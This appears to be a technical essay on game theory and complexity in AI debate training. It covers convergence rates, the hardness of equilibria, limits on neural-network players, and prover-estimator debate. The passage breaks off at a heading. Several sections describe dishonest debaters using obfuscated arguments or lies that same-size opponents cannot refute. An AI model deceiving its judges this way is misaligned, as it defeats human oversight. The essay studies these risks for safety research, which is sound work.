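Developers normally deploy the final network from training, so last-iterate convergence, in which the latest strategies approach an equilibrium, is more useful than convergence of the average. A small change to the rule achieves last-iterate convergence in matching pennies. Each player extrapolates the opponent's latest change, so Alice reacts to $2v-v_{\text{previous}}$ instead of $v$, and Bob does the same with $u$. With the same starting point and step size as before, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 2% a step, and both players are within two percentage points of a fair toss after 86 steps.

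This rule is the optimistic gradient method. Its exploitability falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ multiplied by a factor that is polynomial in the number of strategies. That factor is a serious drawback for text. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the most recent payoffs twice, has regret that depends only on the logarithm of the number of strategies. But Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that its final strategy can remain poor for an arbitrarily long time. For any small $\delta$, they constructed a game with two strategies per player in which the players are still a fixed distance from optimal play after $1/\delta$ rounds.

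The cause is that past wins affect the player's choices for a long time. While one strategy is winning, its weight keeps growing relative to the other's, even after the player is choosing it almost every time. When the opponent adapts, the player needs many rounds to reverse that lead and overshoots the equilibrium in the meantime. The optimistic gradient method adjusts the probability directly. Once that probability reaches 100%, further wins can't raise it, so they don't add to what the player must later reverse.

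Forgetting seems to help in poker too. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time is played again as soon as it becomes useful. Bowling and colleagues calculated both the average and the final strategy for limit hold'em, and discarded the average because it was more exploitable. No theorem guaranteed that the final strategy would be less exploitable, but they could measure exploitability directly, which is not possible for a text debate.

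Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proved that with a small enough learning rate, the final strategies of optimistic multiplicative weights always converge, even in games with several equilibria. ChatGPT helped to prove the key step. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, found that convergence can be extremely slow. In games with a single equilibrium that mixes all the strategies, the number of rounds needed can grow like $e^{1/\delta}$, where $\delta$ now stands for the smallest probability in that equilibrium. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this quantity from about 22,000 to about $10^{43}$, and $\delta$ is at most 0.01 in any equilibrium that mixes 100 strategies.

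Lazarsfeld and colleagues also have a more encouraging result for games with two strategies per player. At least one of the first $T$ rounds has an exploitability of roughly $1/\sqrt T$ or less, even if the last round does not. A developer who saved every checkpoint could use the best one if they had a way to identify it.

Regularization is another way to stop the spiral. It penalizes players for straying from a reference strategy, which pulls them inward. They then converge quickly, but to an equilibrium of the altered game. A weaker penalty keeps that equilibrium closer to the original one but slows convergence. Developers can let the penalty fade during training, but the best known bound on exploitability then shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so reducing exploitability tenfold can take 10,000 times as many rounds.

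*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which reviews these rates, presents a simple way around the problem. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in private but plays the average of everything it has recommended so far. The final strategy is then the average, which is known to converge. Each player can work out what the other's algorithm recommended. If Bob's average is 40% heads after nine rounds and 41% after ten, his tenth recommendation must have been 50%. The same subtraction works on payoffs, so the private algorithms receive all the information they need.

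If the private algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights, exploitability falls as $(\log N)/T$. Reaching an exploitability of 0.1 in the one-message debate would then take only about 100,000 rounds, assuming a constant factor of 1. But each round still involves all $10^{4{,}699}$ messages. The method also requires averaging strategies, which developers can't do by averaging the networks' parameters.

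These rates also assume that players learn what every strategy would have earned. Debaters in training see only their own rewards. For such players, the best bound on exploitability that Cai, Luo and colleagues obtained shrinks as $(N/T)^{1/5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, reaching an exploitability of 0.1 takes about 100,000 rounds per strategy, or 100 million rounds for a game with just 1,000 strategies.

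### What a neural network gains and gives up

A debater's neural network calculates the probability of each next token from the text so far, using the same parameters for every debate, so it doesn't have to store a number for every message or position. Training on one debate therefore changes what the network does in others. If training rewards it for pointing out a misquoted source, it may learn to check quotations in debates about other subjects. Some such generalization is unavoidable, because even a billion training debates would cover a negligible share of the $10^{18{,}796}$ possible exchanges.

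Poker researchers used a simpler kind of generalization before they could solve the full game. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted similar hands into buckets and treated each bucket as one hand, which reduced $3.2\times10^{14}$ information sets to 57 million. Within this simplified game, their strategy could lose at most 0.0022 bets per hand. That guarantee does not cover an opponent who distinguishes between hands in the same bucket, and the researchers could not calculate how much such an opponent would win.

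Bowling and colleagues later measured this for similar programs. Hyperborean 2011, which CFR had trained on a simplified game, lost only 0.008 big blinds per hand to Cepheus, but a worst-case opponent could win 0.106. Another program, CFR-BR, used the same simplification, but its algorithm searched for the strategy that was least exploitable in the full game. A worst-case opponent could win 0.037 against it. About two-thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability therefore came from training against opponents restricted by the same simplification, and the other third came from the simplification itself. Two copies of one language model that train against each other in debate may well share limitations too.

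With fixed buckets, CFR keeps its guarantee within the simplified game. Training a neural network does not have even that guarantee, because the network's parameters affect every position at once. An update that improves a reply in one debate can worsen a reply in another, so training cannot reduce the regret at each position independently, as CFR does. The convergence theorems above also assume that each player's payoff is linear, or at least concave, in whatever that player adjusts. A debater's expected reward is linear in its probabilities over complete plans, but it is neither linear nor concave in the network's parameters, which are what training adjusts.

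## How hard is optimal play when the rules are a short program?

Linear programming is fast relative to the size of a payoff table, but nobody writes out the payoff table of a debate. Instead, a developer specifies the number and maximum length of the debaters' messages and supplies a judge, which may be a neural network. Running the judge on an exchange gives its payoffs. Game theorists use the term "succinct game" for a game described by a program or circuit that computes the payoffs.

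A game's description can be far shorter than its payoff table. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, point out that a game with $n$ players and two strategies each has $n\cdot 2^n$ payoffs, or about $10^{32}$ for 100 players. In the one-message debate, a judge with 100 billion parameters is far smaller than the payoff table, which has $10^{9{,}398}$ entries. An algorithm for debate is therefore efficient only if its running time is polynomial in the length of the messages and the size of the judge. Measuring time this way also makes hardness results more informative, since any algorithm that had to read the whole table would be slow for that reason alone.

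### Debates with many turns

When debaters take turns, backward induction finds optimal play. It takes exponentially long but needs little memory, because it can explore one line of argument, note the result and erase the line before trying the next. In the four-message debate, it would work through about $10^{18{,}796}$ exchanges while storing little more than 4,000 tokens and the judge. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and it contains both NP and PPAD. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that PSPACE differs from P, but nobody has proved it.

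Deciding who wins a game of this kind under best play is PSPACE-complete. To see why it is so hard, take a logical formula $\varphi$ and let Alice and Bob alternately set its variables to true or false. The judge evaluates the formula, and Alice wins if it comes out true. She has a winning strategy exactly when

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\;\varphi(x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)$$

holds, and deciding whether such statements hold is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

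Irving and colleagues used the same fact to show how powerful debate is. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in P. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can settle any question in NP, because Alice can supply a solution for the judge to check. Each further turn lets debate settle questions one level higher in a hierarchy of harder classes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate settles every question in PSPACE.

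One example is a debate about how many primes lie below $2^n$. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, so Bob picks a half to dispute and Alice splits it in the same way. After about $n$ rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Alice's optimal strategy is to give the true count at the start.

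With $n=300$, the judge must do a few hundred additions and one primality test. But the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, or more than $10^{45}$. Alice can't practically find the true count, so her answer will almost certainly be wrong. Bob doesn't know the true count either, but he can beat her by repeatedly challenging one half of the range, no matter which, until it is small enough to count. The debate shows that Alice is wrong, but it doesn't produce the number of primes.

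The same difficulty affects any debate protocol that can decide every PSPACE problem under optimal play, because playing it optimally is PSPACE-hard. If a polynomial-time algorithm could play all these debates optimally, anyone could solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time by running the algorithm for both sides and showing the exchange to the judge. Settling for nearly optimal play doesn't help, because under optimal play Alice is certain either to win or to lose each of these debates, and two strategies within 0.1 of optimal would still reveal which.

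Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded that the limits on debate could come from the models and their training rather than from the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the case that the judge is not the bottleneck. It proves that a judge can settle essentially all of these questions by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so almost all the work falls on the debaters. If a circuit with a million gates can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough.

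### Debates with one simultaneous message

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each submit one message at the same time. Computing the exact value of a succinct zero-sum game of this kind is EXP-complete, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This result is stronger than the earlier ones because EXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. So no efficient algorithm can compute the exact value of every such game, even if P equals NP.

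Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, prove this by building a game that imitates a logic circuit. For each of the circuit's $m$ wires, Alice has one move to claim that the wire carries "true" and another to claim that it carries "false". Bob has moves to punish her for not spreading her probability evenly over the wires, for making false claims (such as that an OR gate outputs "true" when both its inputs are "false"), and for claiming that the final output is "false". Alice can avoid an expected loss exactly when the circuit outputs "true". Since a short program can describe a circuit with exponentially many wires, the value of a succinct game can encode the result of an exponentially long computation.

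The construction also shows why approximately optimal play might be easier to find. Alice's claim about the final output comes up with probability only $1/m$, so even if the output is "false", she can keep her expected loss to $1/m$. With $2^{300}$ wires, that loss is too small to matter to any real player.

Fortnow and colleagues proved that approximating the value to within a small additive error is much easier, though probably still intractable. The problem is complete for a version of the class $S_2^p$, whose definition amounts to a debate in which each side sends one message. If the answer to a question is yes, Alice has a message that wins against everything Bob could send, and if it is no, Bob has a message that wins against everything Alice could send. The class contains NP, so a polynomial-time approximation algorithm would imply that P equals NP.

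They also found an algorithm that would be fast if it could call a subroutine that solves NP problems instantly. It runs multiplicative weights without storing the weights. Alice's probabilities after $t$ rounds depend only on the $t$ messages that Bob has sent, so a list of those messages, together with the judge, fully describes her strategy. For the one-message debate, the list would grow to a few million messages, compared with $10^{4{,}699}$ weights. The only remaining difficulty is searching for good messages, which the subroutine handles by drawing messages from Alice's distribution and finding Bob a nearly best reply.

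Additive error is essential here because finding the value to within a given percentage is harder. That requires distinguishing a game Alice can never win from one she wins with probability, say, $2^{-1000}$, which an overseer would rarely need to do.

### A short list of messages is nearly optimal

An optimal mixed strategy might spread its probability over an astronomical number of messages, but there is always a nearly optimal one that is short enough to store. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and Bob has $N$ pure strategies, Alice can get within ε of the game's value by choosing uniformly from a list of

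$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

pure strategies. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently.

Like the later method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta for general games, the proof draws $k$ messages at random from Alice's optimal mixed strategy. Against any fixed message from Bob, her expected payoff from each draw is at least the value of the game, $v$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, the probability that her average over the whole list is $v-\varepsilon$ or below is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. Bob has $N$ messages, so the expected number that push her average this low is at most $Ne^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. When $k$ exceeds $\ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$, that number is less than 1, so there must be some list for which no message from Bob pushes her average this low.

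In the one-message debate, $\ln N$ is about 10,820, so for an ε of 0.1 Alice needs a list of about 541,000 messages, which would take up about a gigabyte. If payoffs are probabilities of winning and she picks a message from the list at random, her chance of beating the best possible opponent is at most ten percentage points lower than with optimal play.

The theorem gives no efficient way to find this list, because the proof draws it from an optimal strategy that nobody has. There are about $10^{2{,}500{,}000{,}000}$ possible lists, and even checking one would mean ruling out a strong reply among Bob's $10^{4{,}699}$ messages. The algorithm of Fortnow and colleagues produces such short lists, but only with its imaginary subroutine.

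### General-sum games, forgetful players and lower standards

Being zero-sum helps less in a succinct game than in one with a short payoff table. Schoenebeck and Vadhan showed that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player succinct game is EXP-hard in general, and that finding an ε-equilibrium for a small constant ε is $S_2^p$-hard. The proof of the second result starts from a zero-sum game and gives Alice an extra move with a fixed payoff. At any approximate equilibrium, she uses that move more than half the time if the original game is worth clearly less to her than the fixed payoff, and less than half the time if it is worth clearly more. Anyone who finds an equilibrium therefore learns roughly what the original game was worth. Unless P equals NP, succinct games are intractable whether or not they are zero-sum.

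Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that if a player in a zero-sum game may forget what they knew or did earlier, deciding whether they can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even relative to the size of the full game tree. For players who forget nothing, the same paper gives an algorithm that solves the game in time polynomial in the size of the tree. A language model counts as a player who forgets if the start of a long debate no longer fits in its input.

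Lowering the standard of play does not always help either. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied succinct games with many players, none of whom randomize, and required only that no player choose their worst option given what the others do. Deciding whether any combination of moves achieves this is NP-complete, as is deciding whether an equilibrium without randomization exists. The problem becomes easy if a few players are allowed to fail. When each player has ten options, an algorithm can quickly find a combination in which at least 90% of players avoid their worst option, but guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard.

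This result applies to debate only by analogy, because the hardness comes from having many players. In a two-player debate with a win-or-lose verdict, many messages usually lose equally badly, so there is no single worst one to avoid. The result still shows that a weaker goal is not necessarily easier to compute.

### Does the worst case matter?

These hardness results leave open how difficult typical debates are. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that no AI system, however advanced, is likely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems. When a system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does when predicting protein structures, it has probably learned regularities in the instances that nature produces. If this is right, an AI system's main advantage over a human judge may be what it has learned about the world, and a debater would need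 to play well only on the questions that people ask.

That argument is less reassuring for debate than for protein folding, because in debate an opponent helps choose the instances. Suppose Bob multiplies two primes with thousands of digits, one of which ends in 7, and bases his case on the claim that neither prime ends in 7. Alice could refute him by showing the judge the factor that does. But she would have to factor the number first, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. This is an obfuscated argument, meaning a dishonest one that is easy to make but that an equally capable opponent cannot refute. Beth Barnes drew attention to the problem in 2020.

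Relying on learning also raises difficulties. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who must learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. They construct problems that cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes but opposing debaters can never learn. Wrong verdicts can also multiply a learner's mistakes. For any constant $d$ above 1, there is a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of $dk$ mistakes if the judge errs $k$ times.

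### Restricting debate to problems where honesty is cheap

A designer can avoid the hardest games by limiting debate to problems on which an honest debater can feasibly play well. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes this approach for problems that someone could solve in $T$ steps of reasoning, some of which call for human judgment. Roughly, Alice writes out the steps, Bob repeats the work and points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step.

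An honest debater needs on the order of $T\log T$ steps, little more than it would take to solve the problem alone. The number of human judgments stays constant as $T$ grows, so a person supervising a model that drafts long contracts would need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Bob's trick with the primes would not work, because the judge must be able to check every step directly.

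This does not conflict with the PSPACE-hardness of optimal debate, because doubly-efficient debate covers fewer problems. It works only when the debaters can write out reasoning that people could confirm step by step, given enough time. It does not help with a correct answer that a model reaches by intuition and cannot justify in this way.

The newer protocol by Li and colleagues covers claims that rest on many pieces of fallible evidence. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so Alice is wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support. Bob can pick one of the papers she counted at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of catching her. If she says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules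 let him object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she then loses.

Li and colleagues write $\rho$ for the sensitivity of an argument. It is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds support. If each piece of evidence rests on further evidence in the same way, through $d$ levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. Repeating the debate somewhat more than $\rho^d$ times makes him almost certain to catch it. With five levels and 99 papers bearing on each claim, $\rho^d$ is about 1,000, whereas the bottom level alone contains 9.5 billion claims.

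They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers but no knowledge of how people arrive at them. The work required still grows exponentially with depth. At 20 levels, $\rho^d$ is about a trillion, so even an argument that is robust at every step can be too deep for an honest debater to check.

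## Does an equilibrium exist between neural networks of fixed size?

The theorems of von Neumann and Nash assume each player can use any mixture of pure strategies. A trained debater is a single neural network with a fixed number of parameters, so it can express only some strategies and mixtures. Two players with such limits may have no equilibrium.

### How limits on the players can remove the equilibrium

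Suppose Alice and Bob each train a network to play matching pennies, and a network with given weights always shows the same side. Each network then plays a pure strategy, and no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in this game. An equilibrium does exist if the networks can sample randomly. For example, if each network computes a number $w$ and shows heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, then the networks are in equilibrium when both have $w=0$, which gives a fair toss. Language models already choose their tokens by sampling, so they can randomize in this way.

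Sampling doesn't help if a network is too small to hold all the strategies it needs to mix. Suppose Alice can open a debate with either of two false arguments that need different refutations. Bob's network is so small that it can either learn one refutation perfectly or learn both badly and refute each argument only 30% of the time.

If Bob's network has learned only one refutation, Alice should use the other argument. If it has learned both badly, Bob would win at least half the debates by specializing in refuting whichever argument Alice uses more often. So no pair of networks is an equilibrium. The order of moves matters again, because Bob can guarantee himself only a 30% chance of winning, while Alice cannot keep that chance below 50%. With a larger network, Bob would learn both refutations and always win.

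The minimax theorem does not apply here because Bob's set of strategies is not convex. A convex set contains every point between any two of its members. Bob can use a network that always refutes the first argument and never the second, or one that does the reverse, but no single network available to him refutes each argument 50% of the time, which is the midpoint between those two strategies. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, identify this as a general problem. In many games between neural networks, the payoff is well behaved as a function of what the networks do, but a single network may be unable to reproduce the average behavior of two networks with the same architecture as its own.

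### Mixtures over weights

Bob could keep two networks, one for each refutation, and toss a coin before every debate to choose between them. Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem guarantees that allowing such mixtures restores the equilibrium in zero-sum games if the weights range over a closed and bounded set and the payoff changes continuously with them.

In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simpler argument. Computers store weights with finite precision, so an architecture has finitely many weight settings, and the classical theorems apply to mixtures over them. A network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters has about $10^{480{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings. By Lipton and Young's bound from the previous section, a mixture of about 55 trillion such networks is enough to come within 0.1 of optimal play.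 Far fewer may be enough in practice, but training usually produces only one.

It is easy to lose track of this difference. *DUEL* (2026), which trains a "Challenger" against a "Solver" on reasoning about images, correctly uses Glicksberg's theorem to derive an equilibrium in mixed strategies. It then writes the minimax equation for single settings of the weights, $\theta$ and $\phi$:

$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\phi} V(\theta,\phi)=\min_{\phi}\max_{\theta} V(\theta,\phi).$$

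Glicksberg's theorem does not imply that an equilibrium exists when neither player randomizes. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give a simple game with no such equilibrium. Alice picks a number $x$ and Bob picks a number $y$, both between 0 and 1, and Alice pays Bob $(x-y)^2$. If Alice commits first, her best choice is 1/2, and she pays 1/4. If Bob commits first, Alice copies him and pays nothing. If the players can randomize, Bob can choose between 0 and 1 by a fair coin toss, and Alice then pays at least 1/4 on average whatever she does.

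### When sampling can replace a mixture

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall, who remembers everything they have seen and done, can randomize one move at a time and produce the same probabilities as any mixture over complete plans. Suppose Alice picks network A or network B by a fair coin toss, and network A opens the vacation debate with Alaska 90% of the time while network B does so 30% of the time. Once she has said "Alaska", the probability that she picked A is $0.9/(0.9+0.3)=75\%$. A single player can imitate her by drawing the next move from A's distribution with probability 75% and from B's with probability 25%.

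Kuhn's theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, but a network of the same size may be unable to compute it. In the example with two refutations, the equivalent strategy refutes each argument half the time, which Bob's network cannot do.

Perfect recall can fail too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty shoot-out with a forgetful kicker. Alice chooses left or right before the whistle, then forgets her choice and chooses again just before she kicks. She scores only if her two choices match and Bob, the goalkeeper, jumps to the other side.

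If Alice tosses a fair coin at both points, she scores 25% of the time whatever Bob does, and this is the most she can guarantee. If Bob jumps at random, she does better by always choosing left, which scores 50% of the time. But then Bob will always jump left. The game therefore has no equilibrium if Alice must randomize separately at each point. It would have one if she could toss a single coin to choose between "left twice" and "right twice".

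A language model can normally avoid this problem by reading its own earlier tokens. But if it sketches a plan in private notes and those notes drop out of its context before it finishes, it has the same problem as the shooter. Tewolde and colleagues point out that developers may also make agents forgetful on purpose, for example to protect private data. They prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists for forgetful players is NP-hard, even in two-player zero-sum games where only one player forgets.

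### Putting the mixture inside a larger network

A large enough network can contain all the networks in a mixture. Researchers first worked this out for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces fake data, usually images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the discriminator has $p$ parameters and a generator can learn to produce any single image, a mixture of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ generators is enough for an ε-equilibrium, ignoring logarithmic factors. The discriminator then does no better than guessing. The paper also combined the mixture into one network, in which a selector uses part of the random input to choose a generator and switches off the others. This network has roughly $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ parameters,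 or about 100 trillion for a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1.

Gidel and colleagues extended the idea to other zero-sum games, including Colonel Blotto. Their proof starts with small networks, which have an equilibrium if each player may choose among them at random. It then approximates each player's mixture with a short list of these networks and combines the list into one large network. This gives two networks with $p$ parameters each, and neither loses more than about ε to any opponent with roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt p$ parameters. If the constant factor is 1 and ε is 0.1, the guarantee for a network with 100 billion parameters covers only opponents with up to about 30,000 parameters, and a logarithmic factor lowers that figure further.

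The theorem leaves open whether an opponent of the same size could do much better, so the pair may not be an approximate equilibrium of the original game. The theorem also assumes that a network turns one random number into a complete move, whereas a language model samples again for every token. Training can do better than the theorem guarantees, at least in small games. Gidel and colleagues trained two small networks on a three-battlefield version of Colonel Blotto, and the amount that a best-responding opponent could win from them fell during training.

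### GANs without an equilibrium

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) studies generators that cannot reproduce the real data. Suppose the data are numbers from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2, but the generator can only produce bell curves with a standard deviation of at most 1. The discriminator gives each number a score and tries to score numbers from the data higher, on average, than numbers from the generator. Any two numbers' scores can differ by no more than the numbers themselves do, which keeps the scores from growing without limit.

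The generator comes closest to the data when its output is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The real data are more spread out than that, so the discriminator's best response is to score each number by its distance from zero. The generator can then raise its average score by shifting all its output far to one side, and the discriminator has to change its scoring. No pair of strategies in this game is an equilibrium. But if the data are less spread out than anything the generator can produce, the best generator does form an equilibrium with a suitable discriminator, so limited capacity does not always rule out an equilibrium.

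Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard types of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. If the GANs had been at an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its score. In all six cases its score improved rapidly, while its images lost their quality completely. The GANs had produced good images without being at an equilibrium, and the quality depended on the discriminator continuing to adapt.

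Buhl and colleagues suggest essentially this check for debate, and the GAN results suggest that networks can fail it even when training appears to have gone well.

### Charging for computation

Developers may also want to penalize reasoning that takes a lot of time or compute, which can remove an equilibrium even if the players can compute any strategy. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) consider rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 1 for a deterministic strategy and 2 for a random one. If Alice randomizes against Bob, she could instead always play a single move that is a best response to his strategy. Before penalties, she would score at least as well on average, and her penalty would be 1 smaller. The same is true for Bob, so neither randomizes at an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without randomness, so this version has no equilibrium at all.

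If the penalty for randomizing is small, the game still has an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to the penalty. For example, if randomizing lowers a player's payoff by only 0.01 compared with playing a fixed move, both players choosing each move with probability 1/3 is a 0.01-equilibrium. Every move earns zero on average against that strategy, so a player who switches to a fixed move gains only 0.01, by avoiding the penalty.

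Halpern and Pass found that the equilibrium can disappear even when randomizing carries no penalty of its own. Suppose players are penalized only for computation beyond the first 10,000 steps. A program that tosses a fair coin at most $T$ times has $2^T$ equally likely results, which it cannot divide evenly among three moves. It can play each move with probability so close to 1/3 that the error would never matter in practice, so an approximate equilibrium remains. Halpern and Pass also proved that an exact equilibrium exists under natural conditions, such as when randomizing carries no penalty at all.

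### Local equilibria

Gradient training improves a network through small changes to its weights, so it can be expected to find at most a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by a small change. Oliehoek and colleagues warn that a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a Nash equilibrium.

In the game where Alice pays Bob $(x-y)^2$, suppose both choose 1/2. If Bob can move by at most 0.01, he can gain only 0.0001, so this is nearly a local equilibrium. But he would gain 0.25 by jumping to 0 or 1. The game has no exact local equilibrium, because Bob can gain by moving away from Alice whenever they choose the same number, and Alice can gain by moving toward Bob whenever they don't. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that approximate local equilibria always exist for smooth payoffs on a closed, bounded and convex region, provided the permitted changes are small enough relative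 to the gain that counts as negligible.

A player who mixes over a finite set of networks cannot get stuck in this way, because they can always shift a little probability toward a better network, but they still have to find that network. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore define a resource-bounded equilibrium, in which each player runs a limited search for a better strategy and finds none. If both searches are good enough to come within ε of a best response, this is an ε-equilibrium. If the searches are weak, the players may simply have missed a winning strategy.

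### How hard is it to find a local equilibrium?

When a single network minimizes its error, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For two opposing networks, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-complete. An algorithm that can only evaluate the payoff and its gradient may need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

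Their proof required joint constraints, which make one player's permitted choices depend on the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that if the two players face different joint constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is linear in each player's choice. But ordinary debate training doesn't tie one debater's permitted weights to the other's, so it was unclear whether these results mattered for debate.

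*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even without joint constraints, when each player can choose any list of numbers between 0 and 1.

Hardness proofs for general games rely on one player imitating the other, which doesn't work here because if Alice gains by matching Bob, Bob gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead represent each value in a circuit by the distance between Alice's and Bob's numbers, where far apart means 1 and close together means 0. If the numbers stay close when the circuit requires them to be far apart, they give a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem built into the payoff. Every approximate local equilibrium therefore gives a solution to one of the two hard problems.

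The zero-sum structure of debate therefore rules out PPAD-hardness only if the players adjust probabilities over complete plans. If they instead adjust the weights of neural networks, the payoff can be irregular enough for the proof to apply, and even a local equilibrium may be infeasible to find. This is a worst-case result, though, and the payoffs in real debate training may be much easier to handle.

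*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that training succeeds in some easier cases, where the game has a hidden convex structure. The payoff in such a game is well behaved as a function of the networks' outputs, though not of their weights. If each player is a wide enough two-layer network with suitable random starting weights, and the players take turns making gradient updates, they very probably reach an ε-equilibrium of the whole game, in a number of updates that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Width helps because it keeps the weights close to their starting values, where small changes in them still give good control over the outputs.

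The paper mentions debate between language models as a motivation, but its conditions are hard to meet. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as many examples require networks 1,000 times as wide. The payoff must also curve in each player's outputs, but a debater's chance of winning is linear in its probabilities over complete plans. Regularization would add curvature, but it would also change the game.

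### What a larger network could exploit

An equilibrium between networks of one size does not rule out a winning strategy for a larger network. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot reliably distinguish the real distribution from a fixed collection of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a generator that only memorized about 100 million images could therefore still win against a discriminator with a million parameters. Showing the discriminator more real images would not help, because its size limits what it can distinguish.

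In debate, the equivalent is a lie that no network of the debaters' size can refute. If the judge finds the lie persuasive, a debater can tell it in an exact equilibrium between those networks, and further training at that size would not expose it. A developer could train a larger opponent to look for such lies, but even if that opponent found none, a still larger one might find some.

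## What must training achieve for a debate guarantee to hold?

Guarantees for debate usually take the form "if the players are close enough to an equilibrium, most answers are correct". The required closeness can be calculated for one protocol, prover-estimator debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen and five co-authors proposed this protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and corrected their main theorem in July 2026.

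### How prover-estimator debate works

Doubly-efficient debate is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false. But Alice can split the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. In older recursive protocols, Bob has to point to the range that contains one, which would require factoring the number. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making Alice write out her whole argument.

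Prover-estimator debate lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten, and asks Bob only for probabilities:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
3. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She also breaks the question into $q$ subclaims whose answers determine the answer to the question.
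4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
5. A random draw from these new probabilities settles Alice's bet.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for it, through $d$ levels.
7. At the bottom, Alice makes a last bet on Bob's probability, and a human's judgment of the claim settles it.

If Alice bets that a probability $p$ is too low, she receives $1-p$ if the claim is true and loses $p$ if it is false. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 90% chance of containing none. If Alice has no idea where the factor is and bets that 90% is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so she gains nothing on average, even if Bob hasn't found the factor either.

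### What the theorem assumes

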